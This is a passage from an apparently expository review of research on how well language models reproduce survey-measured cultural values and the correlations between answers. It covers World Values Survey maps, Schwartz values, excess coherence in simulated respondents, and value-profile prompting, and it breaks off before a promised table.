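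The test also covers only default positions, so it doesn't refute Daryani and colleagues' accuracy results for country prompting. An instruction to answer as an average human leaves open which humans a model should imitate, and naming Jordan narrows the choice considerably. Daryani and colleagues support their method with correlations above 0.96 between the distributions that models gave under original and altered prompts. These are reassuring, but a correlation can stay high when a new wording shifts every answer in the same direction. Someone would need to repeat the tone experiment with countries named to find out how much tone matters there.

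Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place two of the twelve models on the map because refusals left each without a complete set of answers. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the items on abortion and homosexuality in all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. The other ten models, including four from Chinese developers, were all in the self-expression half.

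*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found a similar pattern using 144 World Values Survey items. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came closest to opinion in the United States, with a similarity of 0.90 out of 1, and was farthest from opinion in Egypt, at 0.79. So a model's default answers don't simply match opinion in the country where its developer is based.

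### Default positions among Schwartz's values

A model can be close to a country on the map without resembling it more generally. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on Schwartz's ten values. They labelled 242 survey items by whether they counted for or against each value, then added up the answers to get ten scores. Most models were farther from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other.

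Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between two populations by combining the difference between their average scores with the difference in the spread of their scores. About 92% of the squared distance between models and countries came from the averages. Matching the averages would shrink a distance of 1 to √0.08, or about 0.28, well below the largest distance between two countries, 0.484. The models' answers also tended to be unusually uniform, with 11 of 21 representative models varying less than the population of any country.

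The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that GPT-4o resembles Finland. The map reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so a model can match Finland on both and still differ from it on many of the other items. Zhang and colleagues' method may also exaggerate the gap. They placed each question in 625 invented situations that varied economic conditions, social norms, risk and hierarchy, whereas the human respondents answered without these situations. The scores also depend on the labels, since the items come from a questionnaire that wasn't designed to measure Schwartz's values.

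Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models can't represent the diversity of human populations. Their evidence supports this for prompts that don't name a country, but it doesn't show how well the same models would estimate Nigerian or Swedish values if asked to.

### Where country prompting helps and where it fails

Wedgwood and colleagues compared four ways of prompting on questions beyond the map's ten items and found that the effect differed greatly between countries. When GPT-5.4 predicted how a person from a given country would answer, its answers moved closer to the survey by an average of 0.114 for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, on a distance scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States. Smaller gains are expected where a model's default answers are already close to the country's, but Qwen3-235B got worse for Britain, Canada and the United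 States. About 40% of its answers for these countries moved away from the survey, and a quarter moved closer.

If Qwen had recalled the British results and picked the single answer that fitted them best, it could not have done worse than its default. It did worse on some items, so it was evidently doing something else, at least on those. It may have exaggerated what it associates with Britain, much as the model that Durmus and colleagues tested exaggerated Russian conservatism.

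The gains also varied by subject. Predictions of religiosity improved most for all four models, while trust in institutions was among the hardest subjects. GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report and predicted too much trust in India. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models retrieve a "coarse but directionally useful cultural schema" for each country. Such a schema resembles a position on a few dimensions more than a full table of survey answers, which would cover trust in courts as well as belief in God. However, people write about religion in Jordan far more often than about Jordanians' confidence in their courts, so patchy recall of individual answers could produce the same result.

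Studies disagree on whether translating the prompt helps. Wedgwood and colleagues found that translating the items without naming a country made little difference or reduced accuracy, which is consistent with what Durmus and colleagues found earlier. Liu and colleagues found that translation usually helped. For China, the average similarity of eight models rose from 0.812 to 0.836 when the English prompt named the country, and to 0.859 when the prompt was also in Chinese. One difference between the studies is that Liu and colleagues asked for distributions, while Wedgwood and colleagues asked for single answers.

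China's position on a value dimension doesn't depend on the language of the question, so a model that relied only on that position should give the same answer in both languages. The gain from asking in Chinese suggests that the wording helps the model use other information. This could be text about the subject by Chinese authors, or memory of the survey itself, since Liu and colleagues used its official translations.

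### Variation within countries

All of these comparisons treat a country as one population. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, instead compared each of ten commercial models with each of 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, scoring how similar the model's default answers to questions about values and opinions were to the respondent's. They chose this survey partly because they think models have very likely memorised the World Values Survey's questions and results.

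A respondent's country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in similarity to Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15% to 22% for the other models. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income and religion, together explained about as much or less. Swedes were the most similar to the models and Bulgarians the least. The gaps between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give each country a similar mix of people, so differences in the make-up of national populations didn't account for the gaps.

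Even together, country and personal characteristics left 57% to 72% of the variation unexplained. For most models, country alone explained much less of the variation on the 21 Schwartz portraits than on the full set of questions. This fits the earlier finding that countries differ more in opinions on particular subjects than in basic values. However, the percentages describe variation in similarity to a model, not in the values themselves.

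A correct map position is only limited evidence that a model can simulate a country's people. The map uses only national averages, so a model could place Sweden perfectly while giving every simulated Swede the same answers.

### Why correct coordinates can't show that a model uses the dimensions

Researchers introduce the map's two axes only when they combine the answers to its ten items, so a table of national answers would place countries just as accurately as a model that uses the dimensions.

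A position on the traditional–secular axis can be accurate even when the model's answers are wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the data of Daryani and colleagues, the models' average rating of how justifiable abortion is was 4.14 out of 10, against 3.23 among survey respondents, an error of 0.32 standard deviations in the secular direction. But the models also estimated that 34.5% of people would choose independence as an important quality in children, against 49.7% in the survey, an error of 0.30 standard deviations in the traditional direction. Averaged over all eight components of the axis, the errors come to only about 0.03. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of averages may not weight countries and years in the same way.

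Errors for a single country could be more revealing. If a model relies on the self-expression dimension and places Thailand too high on it, the model should overestimate trust, happiness and acceptance of homosexuality there, in proportion to each item's loading on that dimension. If the model instead looks up each answer in a table with unrelated mistakes, its errors should go in both directions. But an outdated table could produce the same pattern as the dimension if Thai answers to these items had changed together. A stricter test would use the model's position for Thailand to predict its errors on items outside the map, such as those on immigration or bribery.

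## Whether model answers correlate with one another as human answers do

Comparing the correlations between all pairs of items covers far more of a model's answers than the cultural map, which uses only ten items. It can also distinguish the use of value dimensions from recall, because the two produce correlations of different strength. In the formula for a country's average answer, the dimensions make items rise and fall together, and the unexplained part, u_cj, usually weakens the correlation. Suppose one dimension accounts for half of the variation between countries on each of two items, both loadings are positive, and the unexplained halves are unrelated. The items then correlate at 0.5 across countries. A model that copies a correct table of national answers will reproduce the 0.5, but a model that computes both answers from the dimension alone will produce a correlation of 1, because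 it leaves out the unexplained part.

If a model's answers correlated in the same directions as human answers but more strongly, that would be some evidence for latent value dimensions, although other tendencies of language models can produce the same pattern. Most studies compare simulated individuals or mixed social groups, so they provide only indirect evidence about countries.

### Comparing two correlation matrices

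Researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of items and arrange the results in a square grid called a correlation matrix. They build one from human answers and another from the model's, then compare the entries. The figures below are invented.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion and divorce | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Abortion and obedience | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Divorce and obedience | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
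| **Match in pattern** | | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| **Root mean square error** | | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Pattern match is the correlation between the human column and the model's column. Model A scores a perfect 1 because its correlations are in the right order and proportion, although each is three times too strong. Model B has the lower root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between entries. It has learned nothing about how these items relate, but its correlations stay near zero, so they are never far from a weak human correlation. A researcher who reports only one of these measures can make either model look better.

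Both numbers also need a floor and a ceiling for comparison. To estimate the floor, researchers can shuffle each item's group averages among the groups, separately for each item. This keeps the averages but removes any tendency for the same groups to be high on two items. To estimate the ceiling, they can split the human respondents at random into two halves and compare the matrices from each half, since a model can't be expected to match the human data much better than the two halves match each other.

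### Ten groups and one small model

Williams and colleagues applied this method to 193 World Values Survey items and ten groups: men, women, people over 30, older people, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and Middle Easterners. They prompted Phi-3 Mini, a small model, to answer as a member of each group. They also tested OpinionGPT, whose developers had fine-tuned a version of Phi-3 for each group on posts from Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions. Each version answered each item 500 times. The researchers excluded 18 items with unordered options, which left 175 items, or 15,225 pairs.

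| | Pattern, single items | Error, single items | Pattern, 12 topics | Error, 12 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled human averages (floor) | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Group named in the prompt | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Two halves of the human sample (ceiling) | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Fine-tuning gave more accurate answer distributions than prompting for eight of the ten groups, but prompting matched the human pattern of correlations slightly better. Neither method matched it closely. A pattern match of 0.158 means the model's correlations account for about 2.5% of the variation in the human ones. Averaging the items into 12 broad topics improved the match a little for the prompted model, but the fine-tuned versions no longer matched the human pattern at all.

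Williams and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned versions did worse because each group had its own adjusted parameters, which could diverge from those of the other groups. Prompting uses one set of parameters for all ten groups. If they are right, training a separate model for each country could make the national averages more accurate while distorting the relations between countries' answers.

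The result is weak evidence about language models in general, because it comes from one small model and each correlation is computed from only ten group averages. If the ten groups were a random sample, two unrelated items would have a correlation above 0.63 or below -0.63 about one time in twenty. The ceiling of 0.999 doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because splitting the respondents in half keeps the same ten groups. With ten other groups, the human matrix itself might look quite different. Only Germans and Americans correspond to single countries, and the groups overlap, since a Latin American can also be a man and a conservative. Still, a model that recalled these groups' answers well, or placed each group accurately on the right dimensions, should have scored far above 0.158, so Phi-3 evidently did neither.

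### Answers within one session

Phi-3 answered every item in a separate prompt, so its answers could only show correlations between groups. To study correlations between individuals, researchers need a model to fill in the whole questionnaire in one session, with each session treated as one respondent.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared how answers to 143 World Values Survey items correlate with one another in people and in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The paper's measure, self-correlation distance, combines all the differences between two correlation matrices into one number. This distance ranged from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran) between human populations, and from 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people.

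Models with accurate average answers could still have inaccurate correlations between answers. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its average answers were about as close to American ones as those of another Western country, but its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62. Across all models and settings, answers that were closer to the survey averages tended to have less accurate correlations.

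Self-correlation distance mixes the pattern of the correlations with their strength, but Libovický's other figures help to separate the two. The overall strength was about 1.66 for people and 2.80 for Mistral. Even if Mistral's correlations had the same pattern as people's, it would be 2.80 − 1.66 = 1.14 away from people, which is more than the largest distance between two countries. Llama 3, with the same kind of prompt, had a strength of 1.70 but was still 1.29 away, so its distance must have come mainly from the pattern.

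There is no obvious reason to expect these answers to resemble a population's. Human respondents differ because they have led different lives, but the prompts didn't describe different people, so the sessions differed only through the randomness in the model's word choice. Daryani and colleagues' objection to treating a model's repeated answers as a sample of people applies to correlations as much as to averages.

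Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, deliberately made sessions differ. They had six models fill in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire 300 times with each of five kinds of prompt. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. Three others told the model to answer as a particular person, described by a name, by age, gender, job and hobby, or by a short biography that a model had written. A "value anchor" prompt told it to answer as a person with one particular goal, such as obeying all rules and laws.

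Rozen and colleagues used the correlations between the nineteen values in the models' answers to draw two-dimensional maps. They compared these with the map for 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, the same data in which Schwartz and Cieciuch found the predicted circle. The table shows how far the maps for four of the models, at the least random setting, differ from the human map, with 0 being a perfect match.

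| | Basic | Name | Demographics | Biography | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

With the basic prompt, either answers hardly differed between sessions, or answers within a session were inconsistent across items about the same value. With the value anchor, the values formed a good circle in most models. When a model emphasised one value, it also scored neighbouring values high and values on the opposite side low, and the scores roughly followed a sine curve around the circle.

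A curve like this is enough to produce the whole pattern. Suppose a value's score is the cosine of its angle from the emphasised value, and the emphasised values are spread evenly around the circle. The correlation between any two values across sessions is then the cosine of the angle between them. With nineteen equally spaced values, the correlation is about 0.95 for neighbours, about 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and nearly −1 for opposites.

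These models, from 2023 and 2024, could infer that someone devoted to obeying rules probably cares little for novelty, and they could make such inferences for every part of the circle. This shows that they had learned how values relate. But each prompt supplied one of Schwartz's own values, and models are good at recognising which value a portrait measures. Their training data may also have included descriptions of the circle. Prompts with names and demographic details, which are closer to what researchers normally use to simulate a population, usually produced a worse match to the human pattern. The experiment had no country prompts, so it doesn't show whether the models would place Sweden and Nigeria correctly on the circle.

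### Excess coherence

Mistral's overly strong correlations are an example of excess coherence, in which a model's answers vary too little and are too consistent with one another. Two audits of simulated employees measured it in much newer models. *Plausible but Not Valid*, from August 2026, tested 37 models, and *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), from October, extended the comparison to 47. The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. The models received the age, education, position and other details of 100 of these people and answered all the items as each person. Because the items concern work rather than values and all the respondents came from one country, the audits show how models simulate individuals, not cultures.

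| | All 263 people | The same 100 people | Median of 47 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between items | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Share of variation on the largest single dimension | 28% | 33% | 49% |
| Median reliability of the subscales | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The models matched the human pattern of correlations much better than Phi-3 had. Their median match with the human matrix was 0.73, while the real answers of the 100 people scored 0.92 against the full sample they belonged to. But 42 of the 47 models had a higher average correlation than those 100 people. This higher reliability is a shortcoming here, because the aim was to imitate people, who are less consistent.

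Too little variation and too much correlation often have the same cause. Suppose an item's variation across people has a shared part of 0.22, from a dimension common to all items, and an item-specific part of 0.78. Any two such items correlate at 0.22. If a model keeps the shared part but halves the item-specific part to 0.39, the total falls to 0.61 and the correlation rises to 0.22/0.61, or 0.36. That loss alone would be enough to raise the correlation from the human figure to the models' figure. The real models also lost some of the shared part, because their simulated people differed from each other less than real people did.

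Each simulated person's answers also varied less than a real person's. In the August audit, the standard deviation of one person's answers across items was 0.79 for models and 1.19 for people. Models also distinguished less clearly between related concepts. By a standard test, 67% of subscale pairs within a questionnaire were too closely related to count as separate in the model data, compared with 33% in the human data. *Plausible but Not Valid* suggests that a model may reduce a detailed description to one general impression, such as "hardworking", and base all its answers on that. It may also choose an answer early and repeat it for similarly worded items.

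Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's October audit included 14 "decision models", which return a separate set of probabilities for each item instead of writing out answers one after another. Their average correlation was closer to the human level, with a median of 0.28, but they matched the human pattern of correlations less well. GPT-6 Luna is available in both forms, and its match fell from 0.57 when it wrote the answers to 0.34 when it returned probabilities. Part of the structure in ordinary simulated surveys may therefore come from a model keeping its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. However, the two forms also received differently written prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

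Personality questionnaires show a similar excess. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models varying amounts of information about real people and had them answer as those people. They tested whether personality items had the same loadings for simulated and real respondents, one stage of measurement invariance. In their main comparison, no model passed with any kind of input. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, often stronger ones in the simulated data. Yet Gemma-4-31B reproduced the expected grouping of items into five traits with every kind of input, even demographic details alone. Since demographic details contain little information about personality, the grouping probably came from what the model had learned about the items.

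A model that uses value dimensions and ignores everything particular to a country should show excess coherence, but a model that forms a general impression of a person, repeats its answers or lacks information about that person will also show it. To use excess coherence as evidence about national differences, researchers would have to find it in correlations across many countries, and none of these studies built a matrix of such correlations.

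### Whether item wording supplies the pattern

Items that ask about similar things in similar words will correlate in almost anyone's answers. A person who agrees with "I worry a lot" is unlikely to reject "I often feel anxious", and a language model can detect the connection from the text alone. Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues developed this observation into a semantic theory of survey response, in work on organisational surveys dating back to 2014. According to this theory, the meanings of the items account for much of the correlation structure that researchers attribute to attitudes and traits. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) describes a resulting problem, which is that similar items may draw similar answers even when the concepts behind them don't overlap.

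If wording explains the correlations in a model's answers, those correlations are poor evidence that the model has learned anything about people. Researchers can test this by converting each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its text, and checking whether items with similar embeddings also correlate in human answers. *semanticfa* (2026) did so for a 50-item personality questionnaire, using answers from 874,434 people. Across the 1,225 item pairs, text similarity correlated with the human correlations at 0.46 (margin of error 0.34 to 0.58), accounting for about a fifth of their variation. It also grouped some items incorrectly, splitting most of the extraversion items and several agreeableness items between two mixed factors.

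One difficulty is that embeddings capture an item's subject better than its direction. "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" both concern sociability, but agreement with one predicts disagreement with the other. In the *semanticfa* data, pairs of items from the same trait were only 0.12 less similar when they pointed in opposite directions than when they pointed the same way.

Wording may explain more of the correlation between answers on questionnaires about values. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that embeddings of the item texts recover value dimensions about as well as human answers do. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that, in the 40-item version of Schwartz's portraits, items for the same value generally resemble each other more than they resemble items for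 other values. The resemblance is strongest for stimulation and hedonism, while items about security are no more alike than items about different values. This suggests that if a model relies on wording, its answers should be much less consistent about security than about stimulation. Such a difference would support the wording explanation only if people's answers don't show it too.

The cultural map is harder to explain this way. Questions about happiness, trust, signing petitions and the acceptability of homosexuality all belong to its self-expression axis, but they share few words and have no obvious logical connection. To reproduce the correlations between these questions across countries, a model would need information about societies, whether as value dimensions, separate national answers or general facts such as wealth. Wording also can't show where a country falls on the map. At most,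 it could help a model infer that Sweden is tolerant of abortion from the fact that it is tolerant of divorce.

### From five traits to nine other questionnaires

The best evidence that models can rely on more than wording comes from personality research. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used data from 816 Chinese participants who had completed a 20-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness) and nine other questionnaires on subjects such as stress, anxiety, resilience and coping. They gave models one person's 20 answers at a time and asked them to fill in the other nine questionnaires as that person. They then compared the correlations between scales in the simulated data with those in the real data.

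The models' correlations followed nearly the same pattern as the human ones. R², the share of variation that a straight line through the two sets explains, was above 0.88, and it was 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Liu, Lu and colleagues predicted the nine questionnaires from the Big Five answers using only the similarity of the item texts, R² was 0.52. Wording therefore explains a good deal of the pattern, but the language models reproduced much more of it. The text-similarity method used a ready-made tool for judging whether a document is relevant to a search, and a better method might narrow the gap.

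Recall of national averages can't explain the result, because all the participants belonged to one national sample and would get the same answers. A model might still have learned which scales go together from the many published correlations between personality and anxiety, stress or resilience. Even then, using that knowledge to answer as a particular person requires more than copying a stored answer.

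The models also typically summarised the person in their written reasoning before answering, turning the 20 answers into a short description, such as someone sensitive, prone to worry and rather pessimistic. When Liu, Lu and colleagues replaced the 20 answers with this description alone, R² was still 0.91. They also had other models judge which of the 20 items the reasoning relied on. The weights given to broad traits had a correlation of 0.98 with those in a statistical model of the human answers, but for individual items the correlation was only 0.21. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reaches its answer, so the experiment with the description is stronger evidence. It shows that a short profile is enough to produce the pattern.

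The simulated correlations were again too strong. Gemini's were on average about 1.42 times as strong as the human correlations, and the ratio was above 1 for every model tested. Gemini's ratio stayed at 1.42 when it predicted each item in a separate prompt, so its excess did not come from keeping later answers consistent with earlier ones. Models' internal activations may also show amplification, but that would need separate evidence.

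Correlations between the nine questionnaires were 1.41 times as strong in the simulated data as in the human data, and human carelessness probably does not fully explain the difference. Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that models act as idealised participants who answer without such carelessness. Random errors do weaken correlations, but the average reliability was 0.75 for human answers and 0.87 for simulated ones, which alone would make the simulated correlations only about 0.87/0.75 = 1.16 times as strong. Even perfectly reliable simulated answers would give only 1.33. This calculation is rough because it uses averages, but removing participants who had answered quickly, and perhaps carelessly, strengthened the human correlations by only 8%.

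A simpler explanation is that the models had only 20 pieces of information about each person. Suppose stress and resilience each depend partly on emotional stability and partly on separate events in a person's life. Those events weaken the correlation between the two in real people. A model given only the personality answers has no information about the events, so it bases both predictions on emotional stability, and the predictions correlate too strongly. Any method that makes its best guess from a few facts tends to do this. More exaggerated correlations therefore needn't mean worse predictions, and in this study the models with the largest multipliers predicted individuals best.

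The same reasoning applies to a model that predicts a country's answers from that country's positions on two value dimensions. The personality result carries over in that it shows language models can derive a largely correct pattern of answers on other questionnaires from a short profile. But Liu, Lu and colleagues supplied the profile. With country prompting, the model is given only a name and must work out the country's positions itself, and it may not need them if it remembers the country's answers.

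The result also concerns differences between people in one country, which can't substitute for differences between countries. A model could reproduce the relation between authority and humility among individuals perfectly and still get the relation among countries backwards. The pattern among individuals also varies from country to country, as Libovický's distances between human populations show. A model might apply one idealised set of correlations everywhere, and a sample from a single country isn't enough to tell whether it does.

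## Predicting unseen survey answers from a value profile

The personality experiment covered only one country. Abels and colleagues gave models short value profiles of people in ten countries, so their experiment more directly tests whether such profiles are enough to predict national differences on other questions.

The method aims to fix two problems with ordinary prompts. When Gemma-4-31B was told to answer as a typical human, its answers put it among the Catholic European countries on the cultural map, and naming a country moved it only part of the way to that country's position. The simulated respondents were also too alike. Many of the 2,000 drawn for each prompt landed on the same spot, while real respondents from one country spread widely over the map.

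### From one person's answers to a country's average

To simulate Ghana, Abels and colleagues start with a real Ghanaian respondent's answers to the ten World Values Survey items used to build the cultural map. A language model has already written a one-sentence description of every possible answer, each beginning with "You". The ten sentences that match the respondent's answers form the value profile.

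The model under test receives this profile, an instruction to answer as the person described, and a held-out item with its numbered options. It may reply only with a number, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each option. They repeat this for other Ghanaian respondents and average the probabilities to predict the distribution of answers for Ghana.

Nine of the ten countries and territories lie on the outer edge of the cultural map: Colombia, Ghana, Iceland, Japan, Jordan, Moldova, Puerto Rico, Sweden and Taiwan. The tenth, the United Kingdom, represents the Western countries that training text covers well. The twelve models were three versions of GPT-5.4, two of Gemini 3, three of Qwen 3.5, two of Gemma 4 and two of Ministral 3. They predicted answers to 35 items on subjects such as religion, the economy, democracy and trust in institutions.

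The error on an item is the gap between the predicted and actual national averages, divided by the range of the scale. If the model predicts 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the actual average is 2.5, the error is 0.6/3, or 0.20. Abels and colleagues compared value profiles with three simpler prompts, in which they told the model to answer as a typical human, as a typical person from the country, or as a person with a given age, gender, education and so on.

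### Where value profiles helped

Value profiles gave the lowest error for most combinations of model and country. The simpler prompts already did fairly well for the United Kingdom, so there was less to gain there. The largest improvements were for countries that training text covers poorly, such as Ghana, which greatly narrowed the gap in error between these countries and well-covered ones. Value profiles also gave lower error than the country prompt for most combinations of model and item.

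Larger models tended to do better with value profiles and demographic descriptions, but size had no clear effect with the generic and country prompts. If models answered the country prompt mainly by recall, larger ones should do better with it too, because they usually memorise more. Larger models seem to do better here because they make better use of a description.

Demographic descriptions may be a weak baseline to compare with value profiles, because models exaggerate how strongly demographics predict opinions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a person's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. A profile that states people's opinions makes such stereotyping less likely.

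The country prompt could also have been stronger. It asked for role-play, but Wedgwood and colleagues found that three of their four models did better when asked to predict someone's answer. Abels and colleagues tried fourteen wordings, including one that asked for a prediction, and found only modest differences. The best wording described the task as a social science simulation. However, all fourteen asked how one person would answer, not what percentage of Ghanaians chose each option, which is the request most likely to bring out memorized survey results. The experiment therefore shows that value profiles beat one common way of prompting with a country's name, but a different prompt may draw more information about Ghana from a model.

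Abels and colleagues also used Shapley values to measure how much each of the ten profile items contributed. An item's Shapley value is the average change in error from adding it to different sets of the other items. All ten reduced the error on average, but not in every country. The post-materialist index, for example, improved predictions for Japan and Sweden and worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico. This fits Schwartz's objection that people's choices among the four national goals depend on current events. A model that draws the same inferences from these choices everywhere will be wrong in some countries.

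### Restoring the spread of answers

Value profiles made the simulated answers more varied than the country prompt did, but still much less varied than real answers. Simulated answers commonly vary too little, even with very detailed profiles. In the Baltimore study by Bafna and colleagues, the average variance of the simulated answers was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for the real ones.

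The usual remedy is to raise the model's temperature, which makes its probabilities more even. On a survey scale, this also changes the average answer. Suppose a model gives the four options of an item probabilities of 5%, 80%, 10% and 5%, so that the average answer is 2.15. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The probabilities become 13.5%, 54%, 19% and 13.5%. The average rises to 2.33, closer to the middle of the scale, which is too high if the original average was correct.

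Abels and colleagues add a second adjustment that moves the average back:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(β · r_k)

Here p_k is the original probability of option k, r_k is the option's number on the scale, and q_k is the corrected probability. The ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 100%. A negative β shifts probability towards low-numbered options and a positive β towards high-numbered ones, so the researchers can choose the β that restores the original average. In the example, β is about −0.25 and the probabilities become 18%, 57%, 16% and 9%. The average is 2.15 again, and the variance has doubled from 0.33 to 0.67.

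They chose the temperature for each item using the human answers to all the other items, so the correction never used the answers it was meant to match. The correction brought the spread of simulated answers much closer to the human spread but, by construction, left the errors in the national averages unchanged.

The correction makes each simulated person's answer less certain but preserves its average, so it doesn't fix errors in how simulated people differ from one another. If a model wrongly predicts that religious and secular Ghanaians have the same average confidence in the police, the two averages will still be the same after the correction. The correction also adds randomness to each item separately, which should weaken the correlations between items. This might offset the overly strong correlations that simulated respondents tend to show, but Abels and colleagues report only the spread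 of answers to single items.

### What the country's name adds

Abels and colleagues also added nationality to each kind of description to test whether a value profile makes the country's name redundant. Nationality made a large difference when added to demographic descriptions but only a modest one when added to value profiles. They conclude that the profiles already contain much of what nationality conveys.

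This is probably right, although the design is not entirely clear. All fourteen instructions name the country, and the paper describes the profile as an addition to the instruction. If the instruction still named the country in the test without nationality, the test only measured the effect of naming the country twice. But a second mention is unlikely to have made a large difference to demographic descriptions, so the name was probably missing from one side of the comparison.

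A model is also less likely to identify the country from these profiles than from national averages, because each profile describes one person, and a Swede and a Colombian can easily give the same ten answers.

In the same experiment, Abels and colleagues also gave the models the respondents' survey answers directly, as examples, rather than turning them into sentences. The examples contained the same responses as the sentences, but the errors were substantially larger and nationality again made a large difference. So whether the profile screens off the country depends on both the profile's content and how well the model can interpret it. A model that can't interpret an answer of 3 to an item about petitions may rely instead on what it associates with Ghana.

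It is also unclear whether the country's name should add so little. A Jordanian and a Swede who agree on all ten items may still have different confidence in the courts, because the courts are different. Eight of the 35 held-out items ask about confidence in institutions. If country matters among real people with the same profile, a model should not ignore it. Researchers could check this by predicting the human answers from the ten items, with and without the country, and comparing the improvement with the model's. Abels and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Experiments with other questionnaires have found that the country's name still adds information.

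### Ten answers are more than two dimensions

Abels and colleagues describe their profiles as positions on cultural value dimensions, but the models received ten separate opinions rather than a position on either axis. The models could use any of these opinions without combining them into a dimension.

Suppose Petra thinks God is unimportant but abortion is never justifiable, while Quentin thinks God is very important and abortion is often justifiable. These two items have similar loadings on the traditional–secular axis, so if Petra and Quentin give the same answers to everything else, they have about the same position on it. A model that used only this position would make nearly the same predictions for both, while one that used their separate opinions would predict that Quentin goes to church more often and Petra disapproves more of divorce. Researchers could test which information a model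 uses by comparing real respondents who have similar positions but different answers, or by replacing the ten sentences with a description of the respondent's positions on the two axes and measuring how much accuracy is lost, but Abels and colleagues did neither.

Some of the held-out items are also very close to items in the profile:

| Held-out items | Similar items in the profile |
|---|---|
| Importance of religion, attendance at services, being a religious person, confidence in churches | Importance of God |
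| Whether divorce and suicide are justifiable | Whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable |
| Joining boycotts, attending demonstrations | Signing a petition |
| Satisfaction with life | Happiness |

That makes nine of the 35 items. One can guess without a theory of values that someone who considers God very important also considers religion important. The other 26 items are a better test, especially those on economic policy, military rule and confidence in the police. The paper's comparison by item shows widespread improvement, but it separates the results by model and doesn't discuss them by subject, so it's unclear whether the gains were concentrated on religion and sexual morality.

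The experiment with different descriptions is more informative about how the models generalise. Under one prompt, the writing model only had to produce a sentence that would lead to the right answer. Under others, it also had to avoid suggesting broader conclusions. For instance, saying that a person opposes homosexuality shouldn't make them sound conservative about everything, and saying that they voted shouldn't suggest a passion for politics. The sentences written with this extra instruction gave significantly better predictions.

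By default, models seem to infer too much from one opinion. This is some evidence that they connect opinions along something like a value dimension, and it resembles the excess coherence found in simulated questionnaires. But the predictions improved when the wording discouraged such connections, so at least part of the success of value profiles must come from limiting how far the models generalise.

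Two of the controls described earlier are also missing. One is a regression on the same ten answers. Without it, we can't tell whether the models did better than simple statistics, even if they beat the country prompt by a wide margin.

The other missing control is shuffled profiles. Suppose the country prompt makes a model put nearly all its probability on "strongly agree", giving an average of 1.1 when the real average is 1.9. Simulating a varied set of people would probably raise the average and reduce the error, even if their profiles came from another country. The demographic descriptions also varied from person to person but did worse, which suggests that variety isn't the whole explanation. But models may respond less to a person's age or education than to a stated opinion, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

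Recall is a less likely explanation for the improvement. The held-out answers were already public and may have been in the training data, but the models could equally have recalled them when the prompt gave only the country's name. The profiles must have provided something that the models didn't have or didn't use with the name alone.

### One opinion as a clue to others

*Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment on American beliefs, compared items on the same dimension with items on different ones, which Abels and colleagues did not do. It used a 2018 survey in which 564 people rated 64 controversial statements from "certainly false" (−3) to "certainly true" (+3). Factor analysis had sorted the statements into nine groups, such as beliefs about ghosts, religion, health and partisan politics, and these factors accounted for 72% of the variation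 in the correlations.

For each factor, Chuang and colleagues chose the statement with the highest loading. They gave a model a respondent's opinion of that statement and demographic details, then had it judge other statements as that person. If models connect opinions as people do, the added opinion should improve predictions for statements on the same factor but not for the rest. The table gives the average distance between simulated and real answers.

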